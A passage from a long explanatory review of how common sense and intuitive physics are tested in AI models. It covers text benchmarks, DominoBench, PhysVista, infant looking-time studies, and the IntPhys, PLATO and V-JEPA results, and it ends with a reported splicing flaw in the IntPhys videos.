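*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found that cleaned versions of four common-sense tests were no better than the originals at predicting how well models did on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge. The study ran 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on those eight tasks and on the original and revised versions of WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and a test of social situations. The revised tests mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals.

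When Gevers and Daelemans also controlled for model size and for scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, common-sense scores still helped to predict how well models tracked other people's false beliefs and whether they could follow the physical consequences of actions in a story. The scores were poor predictors of performance on sarcasm and emotion tasks. The physical test did not predict performance on physical tasks especially well, though it should have if it measured a separate physical skill. Some of the eight tasks had only 31 to 100 questions, and none of the models was among the leading ones of 2026, so the details may not hold up. But the study is a good reason not to read "95% on PIQA" as "95% of a person's physical common sense".

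### Harder questions and repeated questions

One answer to these doubts is to write new trick questions and keep them private. SimpleBench does this with questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and the score is an average over five runs. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by late 2025. Claude Fable scored 81.9% in June 2026, and in September the website Tabbit reported 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1.

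A model has now passed the human baseline of 83.7%. However, that baseline comes from only nine people, too few to estimate the general average to within three points. An early version of the SimpleBench site, titled *Simple Bench*, said that English speakers could score over 90%. The scores do clearly show how quickly models have improved, and this is hard to attribute to leaked answers because the questions are private.

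Another way to test common sense is to pose very easy questions repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test from November, has 544 elementary prompts in groups of four close variants. For one prompt, a model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but were consistently right on only 85.8% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

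The drop is less serious than it sounds. Someone who is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, and only 16 of the 544 prompts are in the category for common sense and physical reasoning. The distribution of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with it than with text.

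### Predicting a chain reaction from a picture

The models in that exam are vision-language models. Typically, a second network turns a picture into representations, which the language model processes together with the text. Pictures give the model a source of knowledge about objects that doesn't depend on what people chose to write down.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 such models in November on predicting a chain reaction from a still picture. Each picture is a side view on a visible grid. A figure pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as ledges, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. The model has to work out which figures die, which happens when a moving object touches them. A physics simulator supplies the correct answer.

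The 854 pictures form 427 pairs that work much like Winograd's sentences. The pictures in each pair differ in one quantity, which determines what happens to one figure. In one pair, a small ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw that has spikes above figure C. The ball outweighs a counterweight 1.25 squares wide, so the spikes hit C, but the seesaw doesn't tip if the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

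A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair scores 50% on the deciding figure and 0% on complete pairs. Ferrara tested each model first without a hint and then with one that gave the deciding calculation and its numbers.

| Model | Deciding figure, unaided (%) | Deciding figure, with calculation (%) | Both pictures fully right, unaided (%) | Both pictures fully right, with calculation (%) |
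|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60 | 85 | 16 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 54 | 4 | 8 |

On a subset of 124 pictures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% unaided on the deciding figure, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71%.

Smaller hints helped less. On the same subset, pointing out which step mattered raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 59% to 65%, while giving it the full calculation raised the score to 91%. Ferrara also replaced the picture with exact coordinates in text, which changed the unaided scores of three Claude models by at most six points. So misreading the picture wasn't the main reason these models failed. They apparently failed to work out the number that decides the outcome. However, the full hint included some numbers that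 a still picture can't show, such as a ball's speed, which a model would have to estimate.

Ferrara did not test people, so the results are hard to interpret as a measure of common sense. Most people would see that the seesaw might tip, but without pencil and paper they would probably have to guess whether a quarter of a square makes the difference. The models' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy, because a sensible person who couldn't do the calculation would say that it was too close to call. Four Claude models put the deciding figure's chance of dying at either at least 80% or at most 20% in about two-thirds or more of the pictures, and only 59% to 63% of these confident answers were correct.

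### Physical questions about videos

In October, *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of physical skills, using real and AI-generated videos. It excluded questions that models could answer without watching the videos. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
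|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe where things are and how they touch | 85.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Identify the physical cause of an event | 56.8 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Explain what would make an impossible event possible | 71.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Recognise what the video can't settle | 76.1 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 |
| Estimate the size of one object relative to another | 43.3 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
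| Predict what happens next | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Predict what would happen if something were different | 33.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 49.6 |

All the numbers are percentages of correct answers. Peng and colleagues report no human score. Five people rated the quality of a large sample of the questions, but their ratings don't show how many they would have answered correctly. Some rows are also based on few questions. There were only 60 about relative size, so GPT-6 Sol's apparent decline there is a difference of five questions. Its decline on recognising what can't be known is larger, at about 29 questions out of 180, and fits the overconfidence that Ferrara found.

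Both newer models do well mostly on tasks where the answer is an explanation, and badly on tasks where it is a measurement or a specific outcome. Peng and colleagues made many of the wrong options differ from the right one only in degree, for example an object that stops just before a mark instead of exactly at it. A model can't tell these options apart using an explanation that would fit any video of a rolling ball.

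### Giving a model a simulation

Psychologists have proposed that people often make such predictions by running a rough simulation in their heads, and use quick rules when these are good enough. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, gave a model the same choice. Their simulator is a video generator that draws how a scene might continue, rather than a physics engine that calculates forces.

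Suppose the question is which container the blue fluid would reach if a pink stick were missing.

1. An image generator erases the stick from the starting picture.
2. The video generator continues the scene from there.
3. A vision-language model watches the result and answers the question.

The alternative is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model watches the original video and reasons in words. A small separate network, the controller, chooses between the two methods from the first frame and the question. To train it, the researchers had a model answer each training question five times with each method. The controller's target was

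y = p(sim) / [p(sim) + p(words)]

where the two p's are the shares of correct answers. If simulation was right four times in five and words twice in five, y = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The controller picks simulation when its estimate of y is above 0.53, a little over half because simulation costs more.

On questions about what would happen to a fluid if something were different, simulation scored 10 points higher than reasoning in words with Gemini 3 Pro, and 17 points higher with a small Qwen model of 4 billion weights. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, reasoning in words scored 27 points higher. Results for ordinary predictions were mixed. Using the controller gave the best average score. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini choose the method instead, it almost never picked simulation, so it apparently couldn't identify which questions its own reasoning would get wrong.

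The scores were still low, and there is no human score to compare them with. Even with the simulation, Gemini 3 Pro got only 54% on the altered fluid scenes, and this fell to 44% when it reasoned for longer about the generated clip. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Still, the pattern makes sense, because words are enough to describe a ball as bouncy, but following a fluid past several sticks requires keeping track of where everything is.

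### General knowledge and exact positions

DominoBench gives the cleanest comparison of these two kinds of question because both occur in the same pictures. The four Claude models that answered all 854 items were right 85% to 90% of the time about figures whose outcome was the same in both pictures of a pair, and 57% to 61% of the time about the figure whose outcome changed. They also gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half of the pairs. General knowledge of how balls and seesaws behave is enough to answer many of the questions, but not those where the outcome depends on a difference of a quarter of a square.

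Models have trouble with positions in photographs even when they don't have to calculate anything. DominoBench's grid makes lengths easy to read, which may be why exact coordinates helped so little. PhysVista's videos have no grid, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored only 35% on relative sizes.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) contains questions that people answer at a glance and, unlike DominoBench and PhysVista, includes a human score. People passed 93.1% of the questions, whereas GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, gives several examples in its post *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One question is whether two more books would fit on a pictured library shelf. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was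 too little space. All three models also described the taut chains on a horse-drawn plough as slack.

Elorian presumably picked examples that every model failed, so they aren't typical. But the gap of about 40 points is much larger than any gap that remains in the text tests, and it involves the kind of knowledge that LeCun said text leaves out. The models can surely state that books fit into gaps and that a chain under load is tight, but they seem to have trouble connecting these facts to what is in the picture.

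### Do the errors shrink, and do right answers amount to understanding?

Models have made fewer errors on text with nearly every generation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master in months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Progress on images has been uneven. In PhysVista, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were far better than their predecessors at ordering frames, but GPT-6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.2 at predicting what happens next. GPT-6 Sol wasn't OpenAI's strongest model of its generation, so this may understate the progress. On DominoBench, OpenAI's models improved from 59% to 75% on the deciding figure within a generation, while Claude Opus 5.5 did hardly better than Opus 4.1. It would be rash to call any of these errors permanent, given what happened to HellaSwag.

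Some philosophers and linguists would deny that even a perfect score shows understanding. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. This prediction was reasonable at the time, but current chatbots can give sensible advice about unfamiliar emergencies. One can still say that chatbots don't understand their own advice, but this no longer helps to predict what they will get wrong.

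The best argument that language models understand is that they can answer questions about new cases, which is how people judge each other's understanding. A teacher who wants to know whether a child understands why cups break will ask about a cup the child hasn't seen, perhaps a plastic one or one that lands on a carpet. Models pass this kind of test on a huge range of subjects, including on private questions written to trip them up. Anyone who demands more of a model than of a child needs a reason to think the model's right answers come from something unreliable.

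Models' inconsistency is a better reason to doubt that they have common sense than the octopus thought experiment. When a person gets a question right, we can usually infer that they will get similar ones right, but Gevers and Daelemans found that this inference often fails for models. A model may also explain correctly how a seesaw works, then give the same confident answer whether or not the counterweight is heavy enough. A person who understood seesaws would know that the answer depended on the calculation, even if they couldn't do it.

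A practical standard for common sense, based on Levesque's pairs, is whether a model's answer changes when the deciding fact does. A model that gets 90% of paired sentences right must get both sentences right in at least 80% of the pairs, so by this standard language models understood sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase some years ago. Their understanding of physical scenes is much less consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol got both pictures fully right in 40% of DominoBench's pairs. People haven't been tested on the same pictures, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 60% is due to a lack of common sense and how much to difficult mechanics.

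## How is intuitive physics tested, and what did the first learning systems achieve?

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists infer what they expect from how long they look. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds this way.

1. A baby watches a screen swing on a hinge through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and back again. The experimenters repeat this until the baby looks for only about half as long as at the start. Psychologists call this loss of interest habituation.
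2. An experimenter places a box in the screen's path.
3. In the possible event, the screen rises, hides the box and stops when it reaches it. In the impossible event, the screen keeps going until it lies flat, as though the box had gone.
4. The experimenters time how long the baby looks at each event.

The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had just grown bored of watching the screen make the same full swing. Babies in a control group, who saw the same movements with no box in the way, showed no such preference. The longer look suggests that the babies expected the hidden box to still be there and to stop the screen. Tests of this kind are called violation-of-expectation tests.

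*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) gives rough ages for the main findings. At two to four months, babies show object permanence and expect objects to move along continuous paths. They understand support at about six months, gravity and inertia at eight to ten months, and at ten to twelve months they understand that objects keep their shape. They understand solidity about as early as permanence. For example, four-month-olds look longer if a falling ball turns up underneath a shelf that should have stopped it. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* reports that babies also have different expectations for liquids and solids by about six months.

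Infants develop these abilities more gradually than the ages imply. In Baillargeon's studies of support, three-month-olds seemed to expect a box to stay up if it touched a platform anywhere, even on the platform's side. Babies a few months older expected the box to fall unless enough of its base rested on the platform.

### Does looking longer show knowledge?

Babies don't usually search for a toy hidden under a cloth until they are about eight months old. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that younger babies don't know the toy still exists. If looking times show that they do know, it is odd that they don't search for it, though they may just find it hard to plan how.

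Some psychologists think the looking times have a simpler explanation. The full swing of the drawbridge involves more movement than the short one, and babies who haven't finished taking in an event sometimes prefer to see it again. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues left out the habituation stage and found that babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way. Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites a study of object permanence in which continuous measurements of babies' pupils revealed changes that a total would have hidden.

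The best evidence that babies respond to the impossibility itself is how they behave after seeing an impossible event. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds a toy that seemed either to pass through a wall or to float in the air, then let them play with it. Babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. A preference for novelty or movement wouldn't explain why they chose the test relevant to what they had seen. But eleven-month-olds have had far more experience than the babies in the drawbridge study, so the evidence for the youngest babies remains more doubtful.

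### Core knowledge and its rivals

Spelke's core-knowledge hypothesis is that babies start life with a few principles about objects, for instance that they hold together, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Later learning adds to these principles. Piaget thought that babies build such knowledge through their own actions. Others think babies could learn it from regularities in what they see. Baillargeon thinks babies have some built-in principles and learn separate rules for different kinds of event, such as support and containment.

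Knowledge that babies show at an early age may still be learned, because a baby of two and a half months has already been awake for roughly 600 hours, at about eight hours a day. Experiments with animals avoid this problem because researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. These experiments suggest that some species have basic expectations about objects from birth. Researchers can't control a human baby's experience in this way, but they can build machines with and without the proposed inborn knowledge and compare what the machines learn.

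### Judging a tower by simulation

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, tested the idea that people run a rough simulation in their heads, which they compare to the physics engine of a video game. They asked 13 people to look at 60 towers of ten blocks each and rate from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. Their model judged the same towers as follows:

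1. Take the true position of each block and shift it at random, typically by about a fifth of the length of the block's shorter side. This represents a person's uncertainty about what they see.
2. Add a small random push, about as strong as a light tap.
3. Run a physics simulator and record what share of the blocks fall.
4. Repeat with new random shifts and pushes, and average the results.

If 6, 7, 0, 8 and 9 blocks fell in five runs, the model's answer would be 60%.

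The model's answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.64 without the random shifts and pushes. People's judgements agreed with the exact simulation 66% of the time, and the noisy model accounts for many of their mistakes. For example, one tower was balanced just well enough to stand, but people rated it among the least stable. Almost any small shift would have brought it down, so the noisy model also predicted that it was almost certain to fall.

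Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise that best fitted these ratings, so the 0.92 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Their follow-up experiments are more convincing because they reused the same settings. When people predicted which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version of the model that ignored weight. Formulas that used only features such as a tower's height did worse than the model in every experiment. People's answers varied about as much as they would if each judgement were based on three to seven runs of the model.

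*Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids, but leaves open whether people switch to qualitative reasoning when a simulation would take too much effort. They probably do in some cases, since no one needs to imagine how water sloshes in a sealed jar to know that it won't leak. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that noisy simulations match people's predictions on many tasks, but points out that a set of sufficiently general rules might match them equally well.

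The experimenters also gave the tower model the positions of the blocks, whereas a person has to work them out from a picture. In 2019, Smith, Mei and colleagues combined a simulator with a network that finds the objects (*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*). Their system, ADEPT, describes every object as either a thin slab or an egg-like ellipsoid, so it represents a toy rabbit as an ellipsoid. This helps it handle unfamiliar objects, and it resembles the way young babies follow an object without noticing changes in its shape.

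ADEPT keeps many guesses about where everything is, including objects behind a screen. The simulator moves each guess forward in time, and guesses that fit the next frame gain weight. The surprise at time t is

surprise(t) = −log p(what appears at t | everything before t)

and the video's surprise score is the highest value it reaches. This has the same form as a language model's loss on a single token, so less probable observations score higher. Under ordinary physics, an object that vanished would make every guess wrong at once. ADEPT therefore gives objects a tiny chance of appearing, vanishing or changing speed for no reason, which lets it carry on after an impossible event.

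Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight kinds of impossible event from infant research, including the drawbridge. It gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 79% of matched pairs, while the best of three ordinary networks did so in 63%. It came close to adults' ratings on six of the eight kinds. Its worst result was 68%, on objects that seemed to pass through a wall. In one such video, the ball was only slightly further along than ADEPT predicted, so it treated the difference as a small error of vision and ignored the wall in between. ADEPT is good evidence that a rough description of objects is enough for many of these tests, but its designers programmed the physics and trained only the vision.

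### Learning from falling towers

People may instead judge a scene by comparing it with similar ones they remember, an account that *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* calls memory-based. A network trained on many examples works more like this than like a simulator. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) generated 180,000 simulated towers of two, three or four blocks, half of them stable. They kept 12,288 for testing and used the rest to train several networks to predict from a single picture whether a tower would fall. One of them, PhysNet, was also trained to predict where each block would be up to four seconds later.

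PhysNet judged 89.1% of the simulated test towers correctly, more than any of the ten people tested. On photographs of 493 real towers it scored 66.7%, about the same as people. GoogLeNet scored highest on the real towers, at 69.0%. It had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Without that training, it scored 59.2% on the real towers, though its score on simulated towers did not change.

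On the real towers, a simple classifier that used GoogLeNet's ImageNet features, without retraining the network itself, already scored 62.5%. Full training on the simulated towers added only about four to seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points on each score. One reason for the small gain may be that the real blocks had different physical properties from the simulated ones.

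Lerer and colleagues tested whether PhysNet had learned more than its training examples by leaving out one tower size at a time. When they left out three-block towers, accuracy on simulated three-block towers fell from 87.9% to 84.5%. When they left out four-block towers, the tallest in the set, accuracy on those fell from 84.7% to 77.3%. They also covered parts of each picture with a grey patch and found that PhysNet's predictions depended most on the unstable joints between blocks. PhysNet had evidently learned something general about stability, but its accuracy fell more on towers taller than any it had trained on.

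Learning to answer this one yes-or-no question took well over 100,000 labelled examples. As *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes, a simulator can answer many other questions about the same tower. People can also say which way it will fall, or what would happen if the bottom block were made of lead, without more training.

### Sets of videos that cancel visual bias

A system can pass a test of impossible events by detecting something irrelevant. If videos with two cups in them are harder to predict than videos with one, and more of the impossible videos contain two cups, then a system that is simply bad at cups will seem to know physics. Riochet and colleagues designed IntPhys to prevent this. Each set has four videos in which a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops again:

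- one object before and one after (possible)
- two before and two after (possible)
- one before and two after (impossible)
- two before and one after (impossible)

A system passes a set if its total surprise score is higher for the two impossible videos than for the two possible ones. Suppose a system adds one point of surprise for every object in the last frame. The possible videos then total 1 + 2 = 3 points, and the impossible ones 2 + 1 = 3, so the bias cancels out. Both pairs contain the same frames in a different order.

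The benchmark covers objects that appear, vanish, change shape or jump between places, either in plain view or behind a screen. Its training set has 15,000 videos, all of physically possible events. Riochet and colleagues trained networks to predict later frames from earlier ones. Predicting pixels worked badly, particularly for small objects, so they had the networks predict simplified pictures that marked only background, screens and objects. The table gives error rates for their main network and for people. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

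| Impossible event | Network, whole sets: visible / hidden (%) | Network, single videos: visible / hidden (%) | People, single videos: visible / hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or vanishes | 7 / 52 | 37 / 50 | 18 / 30 |
| Object changes shape | 11 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 22 / 30 |
| Object jumps | 32 / 51 | 46 / 50 | 28 / 47 |

People judged the videos one at a time, which is much harder than comparing videos within a set, so the last two columns make the fairer comparison. When the event happened behind a screen, the network scored around chance under every scoring method. A system can detect many visible changes just by noticing that an object has suddenly changed between frames, but to detect a hidden change it must remember what was there. People also scored close to chance on hidden jumps, perhaps because many didn't track how fast the objects had been moving.

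ADEPT passed 73% of its comparisons on the object-permanence part of IntPhys. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) reports a clear improvement, mostly on hidden events, though its system still struggled with hidden jumps. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists error rates of 24%, 17% and 28% for another system on the three kinds of event, but does not separate visible events from hidden ones.

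### Will the two objects touch?

A system might give impossible events high surprise scores and still be unable to use its expectations for anything. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests prediction directly, using eight kinds of simulated scene, including dominoes, rolling objects, containers and cloth. A person or model sees the first 1.5 seconds of a video and has to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one by the time everything stops moving. The same question works for very different scenes. In a stack of blocks, for example, the answer may depend on whether the stack collapses.

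People were right 71% of the time. When a teetering object happened to go the less likely way, they often agreed on the wrong answer. None of the networks that learned from video came close to human accuracy. Networks that represented separate objects generally did better than similar ones that didn't, but the best video-based results came from networks that had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

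Bear and colleagues then tested whether the video networks' predictions helped. They trained a small classifier to answer the question from a network's representation of each video's opening, with or without its predictions of what came next. Adding the predictions made no difference. Using the whole video raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, so the representations held some information about contact, but the networks failed to predict it from the opening.

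Other networks received the exact position and shape of every object from the simulator, and the best of these matched human accuracy overall. They learned from examples how objects move, so the physics was apparently learnable. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was getting a physical description of the scene from pixels. That seems right, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of better vision, because the exact data included surfaces that no camera or person could have seen.

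### PLATO

In 2022 a team at DeepMind published PLATO, which learned its physics from video but had a design based on theories of infant development. It works with separate objects throughout:

1. The dataset supplies an outline of every object in every frame, and keeps each object in the same numbered slot from frame to frame.
2. A perception network compresses the picture of each object into a code of 16 numbers.
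3. A second network keeps a separate memory for each object, calculates how the objects affect one another, and predicts every object's code in the next frame.
4. During testing, PLATO turns the predicted codes back into a picture. The surprise score is the squared error of the pixels, added up over the whole video.

The full training set had 300,000 short simulated videos of objects rolling, colliding, falling into containers and so on, with no impossible events. For the test, the team made 5,000 sets of four videos for each of five physical concepts. As in IntPhys, the possible and impossible videos in a set used the same frames. They also used the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a system couldn't succeed just by noticing a sudden change.

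To test whether the object structure mattered, the team built a version that compressed the whole scene into a single code of 128 numbers, the same total as in PLATO's eight slots. Its network for predicting the next frame had about four million more weights than PLATO's.

| Concept | Impossible event | PLATO (% correct) | Single code (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without appearing between them | 89 | 71 |
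| Directional inertia | A ball bounces off a block in the wrong direction | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity | A block falls through the bottom of a container and the floor | 72 | 50 |
| Object persistence | A plank falls flat over an object as if it had vanished | 68 | 51 |
| Unchangeableness | Objects change places behind a curtain | 66 | 49 |

The numbers are averages over five training runs, and chance is 50%. PLATO scored above chance on every concept. The single-code version scored at chance on three concepts, and its results on the other two varied widely between runs. Without retraining, PLATO also scored between 77% and 97% on three of ADEPT's scenarios, which contained unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins.

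In a separate experiment, the team trained PLATO's prediction network on only 50,000 two-second videos, or about 28 hours, and the average score was still about 75%. This is the source of the common claim that PLATO learned intuitive physics from 28 hours of video, but its perception network had already trained on frames from all 300,000 videos, or about 167 hours. If the number of training steps stayed the same, as the team's description implies, the prediction network also went through the smaller set more than 3,000 times. The amount of distinct video is still small compared with the 600 waking hours of a ten-week-old, though a baby doesn't see each event thousands of times.

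PLATO also had help that babies don't get. The outlines and slots identified which pixels belonged to which object, and which object was which after a screen had hidden it. That is a large part of what object permanence requires, but not all of it, because PLATO gave no sign of detecting impossible events before its prediction network had been trained. The single-code version didn't get the outlines, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the object structure from that of the extra information. In early experiments with training videos more like the tests, PLATO's advantage was much smaller, so representing objects separately apparently helped most when the network had to apply what it had learned to new kinds of event.

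### What was settled by 2022

By 2022, researchers had shown that a network trained to predict ordinary videos could learn some of the expectations that babies have, provided that it was told where the objects were. This weakens one argument for core knowledge, that such expectations must be inborn because nobody could learn them by watching. It doesn't rule out that babies are born with them, and PLATO's need to be told where the objects were fits the idea that babies start with some way of dividing a scene into things. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote an editorial to accompany the PLATO study, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

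Nobody had yet shown that object structure has to be built in. The networks that failed without it were small, and most had trained on a few thousand to a few hundred thousand simulated videos. With more varied data, they might have learned to pick out objects themselves. V-JEPA, which has no built-in object structure, later did far better on IntPhys after training on natural video.

It was also unclear how much a good surprise score meant. The tests compared possible and impossible events in simple scenes, usually by adding up or averaging a model's errors over a video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* points out that a single score doesn't show whether the error came from the impossible event or from something else in the scene. No system that learned from video alone matched people on Physion, where the task was to predict what would happen next.

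## Do models that learn by watching video come to expect what objects do?

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested whether V-JEPA had learned any intuitive physics from predicting the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. The model had trained on two million clips of people cooking, playing sport and moving things around. Unlike PLATO's training videos, these clips came without outlines of the objects. The researchers gave V-JEPA violation-of-expectation tests without training it any further.

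### From prediction error to a surprise score

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball has gone. The researchers calculated V-JEPA's surprise score for such a video as follows:

1. From the encoder's representations of a few frames, the predictor predicts those of the frames that come next. The earlier and later frames usually add up to 16, which cover two or three seconds.
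2. The surprise at time t is the difference between this prediction and the target encoder's representations of the later frames: S(t) = ‖P(E(earlier frames)) − Ē(later frames)‖₁
3. The window moves forward by two frames and the calculation repeats until the video ends.
4. The video's score is either the average of all the values of S(t) or the highest one.

V-JEPA gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

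On IntPhys's object-permanence videos, impossible videos scored only slightly higher on average than possible ones (about 0.57 versus 0.56), and scores varied by more than this among videos of the same kind. Almost all of a score therefore reflects how hard the ordinary contents of the scene are to predict, and this part cancels out when a possible video is compared with a closely matched impossible one. When V-JEPA had to judge a video on its own, the highest score within the video worked better than the average, because a brief impossible event can cause a spike that averaging would hide.

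### What the first tests found

The largest V-JEPA model was correct on 98% of pairs from the public part of IntPhys, which has about 180 pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, a larger set of simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. Two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did only slightly better than those networks when the researchers asked them which of two videos broke the laws of physics. Gemini did not pick a video in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors.

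Random networks are a useful comparison because some pairs contain accidental clues. The table compares 20 random networks with five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA on instructional videos. It covers only the properties on which V-JEPA was reliably better.

| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA (% correct) | Random weights (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: objects don't appear or vanish | 86 | 51 |
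| IntPhys: objects move along continuous paths | 86 | 51 |
| IntPhys: objects keep their shape | 84 | 52 |
| GRASP: unsupported objects fall off platforms | 98 | 58 |
| GRASP: dropped objects fall | 75 | 55 |
| GRASP: objects don't appear or vanish | 71 | 54 |
| GRASP: objects move along continuous paths | 65 | 55 |
| GRASP: moving objects don't change course by themselves | 62 | 54 |
| InfLevel: objects don't appear or vanish | 72 | 53 |

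V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity and collision, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. Its short time window could explain the InfLevel failures. It can process only three or four seconds of video at a time, but to predict whether an object will drop through a cup, it must remember from an introductory clip whether the cup has a bottom. The GRASP failures on solidity and collision are more informative because they concern how one object affects another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to act on objects to learn how they interact.

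The percentages are also best-case scores, because for each property the researchers tried several numbers of earlier frames and reported the highest score. They did this for every model, which keeps the comparison fair, and V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly when they fixed the number at two frames. But GRASP scores depended heavily on this choice, even for random networks. GRASP scores also differ widely between studies. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists 73% for one V-JEPA model and 53% for one version of its successor, V-JEPA 2. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 57.8% for a model that also learned from series of physical measurements, about two points more than a similar model trained on video alone.

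Two further experiments tested how much video and how large a network V-JEPA needs. It still scored over 70% on each IntPhys property after training on only 128 hours of distinct video, about what a newborn sees in 16 days. But the researchers kept computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through each clip about 2,000 times. A network with 115 million weights, small by current standards, scored over 85%. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained only on short clips of hands moving objects scored close to chance, although that collection is the one designed to teach motion.

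The largest V-JEPA matched or beat people at judging IntPhys's private test videos one at a time. It was wrong about visible events 8–12% of the time, compared with 18–28% for people, and about hidden events 28–44% of the time, compared with 30–47% for people. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a general way of learning is enough to acquire intuitive physics, without "hardwired core knowledge".

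As a claim about what machines need, this would follow if the scores measured what they seemed to measure.

### A flaw in the IntPhys videos

In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues reported a flaw in IntPhys (*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*). Most of the team work at Meta, and one of them, Emmanuel Dupoux, had helped create IntPhys and run the V-JEPA tests.

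Each impossible video in IntPhys joins the beginning of one simulated recording to the end of another. Each recording has its own faint noise, of one or two levels of brightness out of 255. The noise changes at the join, a change that people can't see but a program can detect. If the impossible event happens behind a screen, the join may come seconds before the screen drops and reveals it.

To measure how much this reveals, the team wrote a detector that uses no knowledge of objects or physics. It finds the first frame in which the two videos of a pair differ, then picks the video whose still background changes more at that frame. The detector was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

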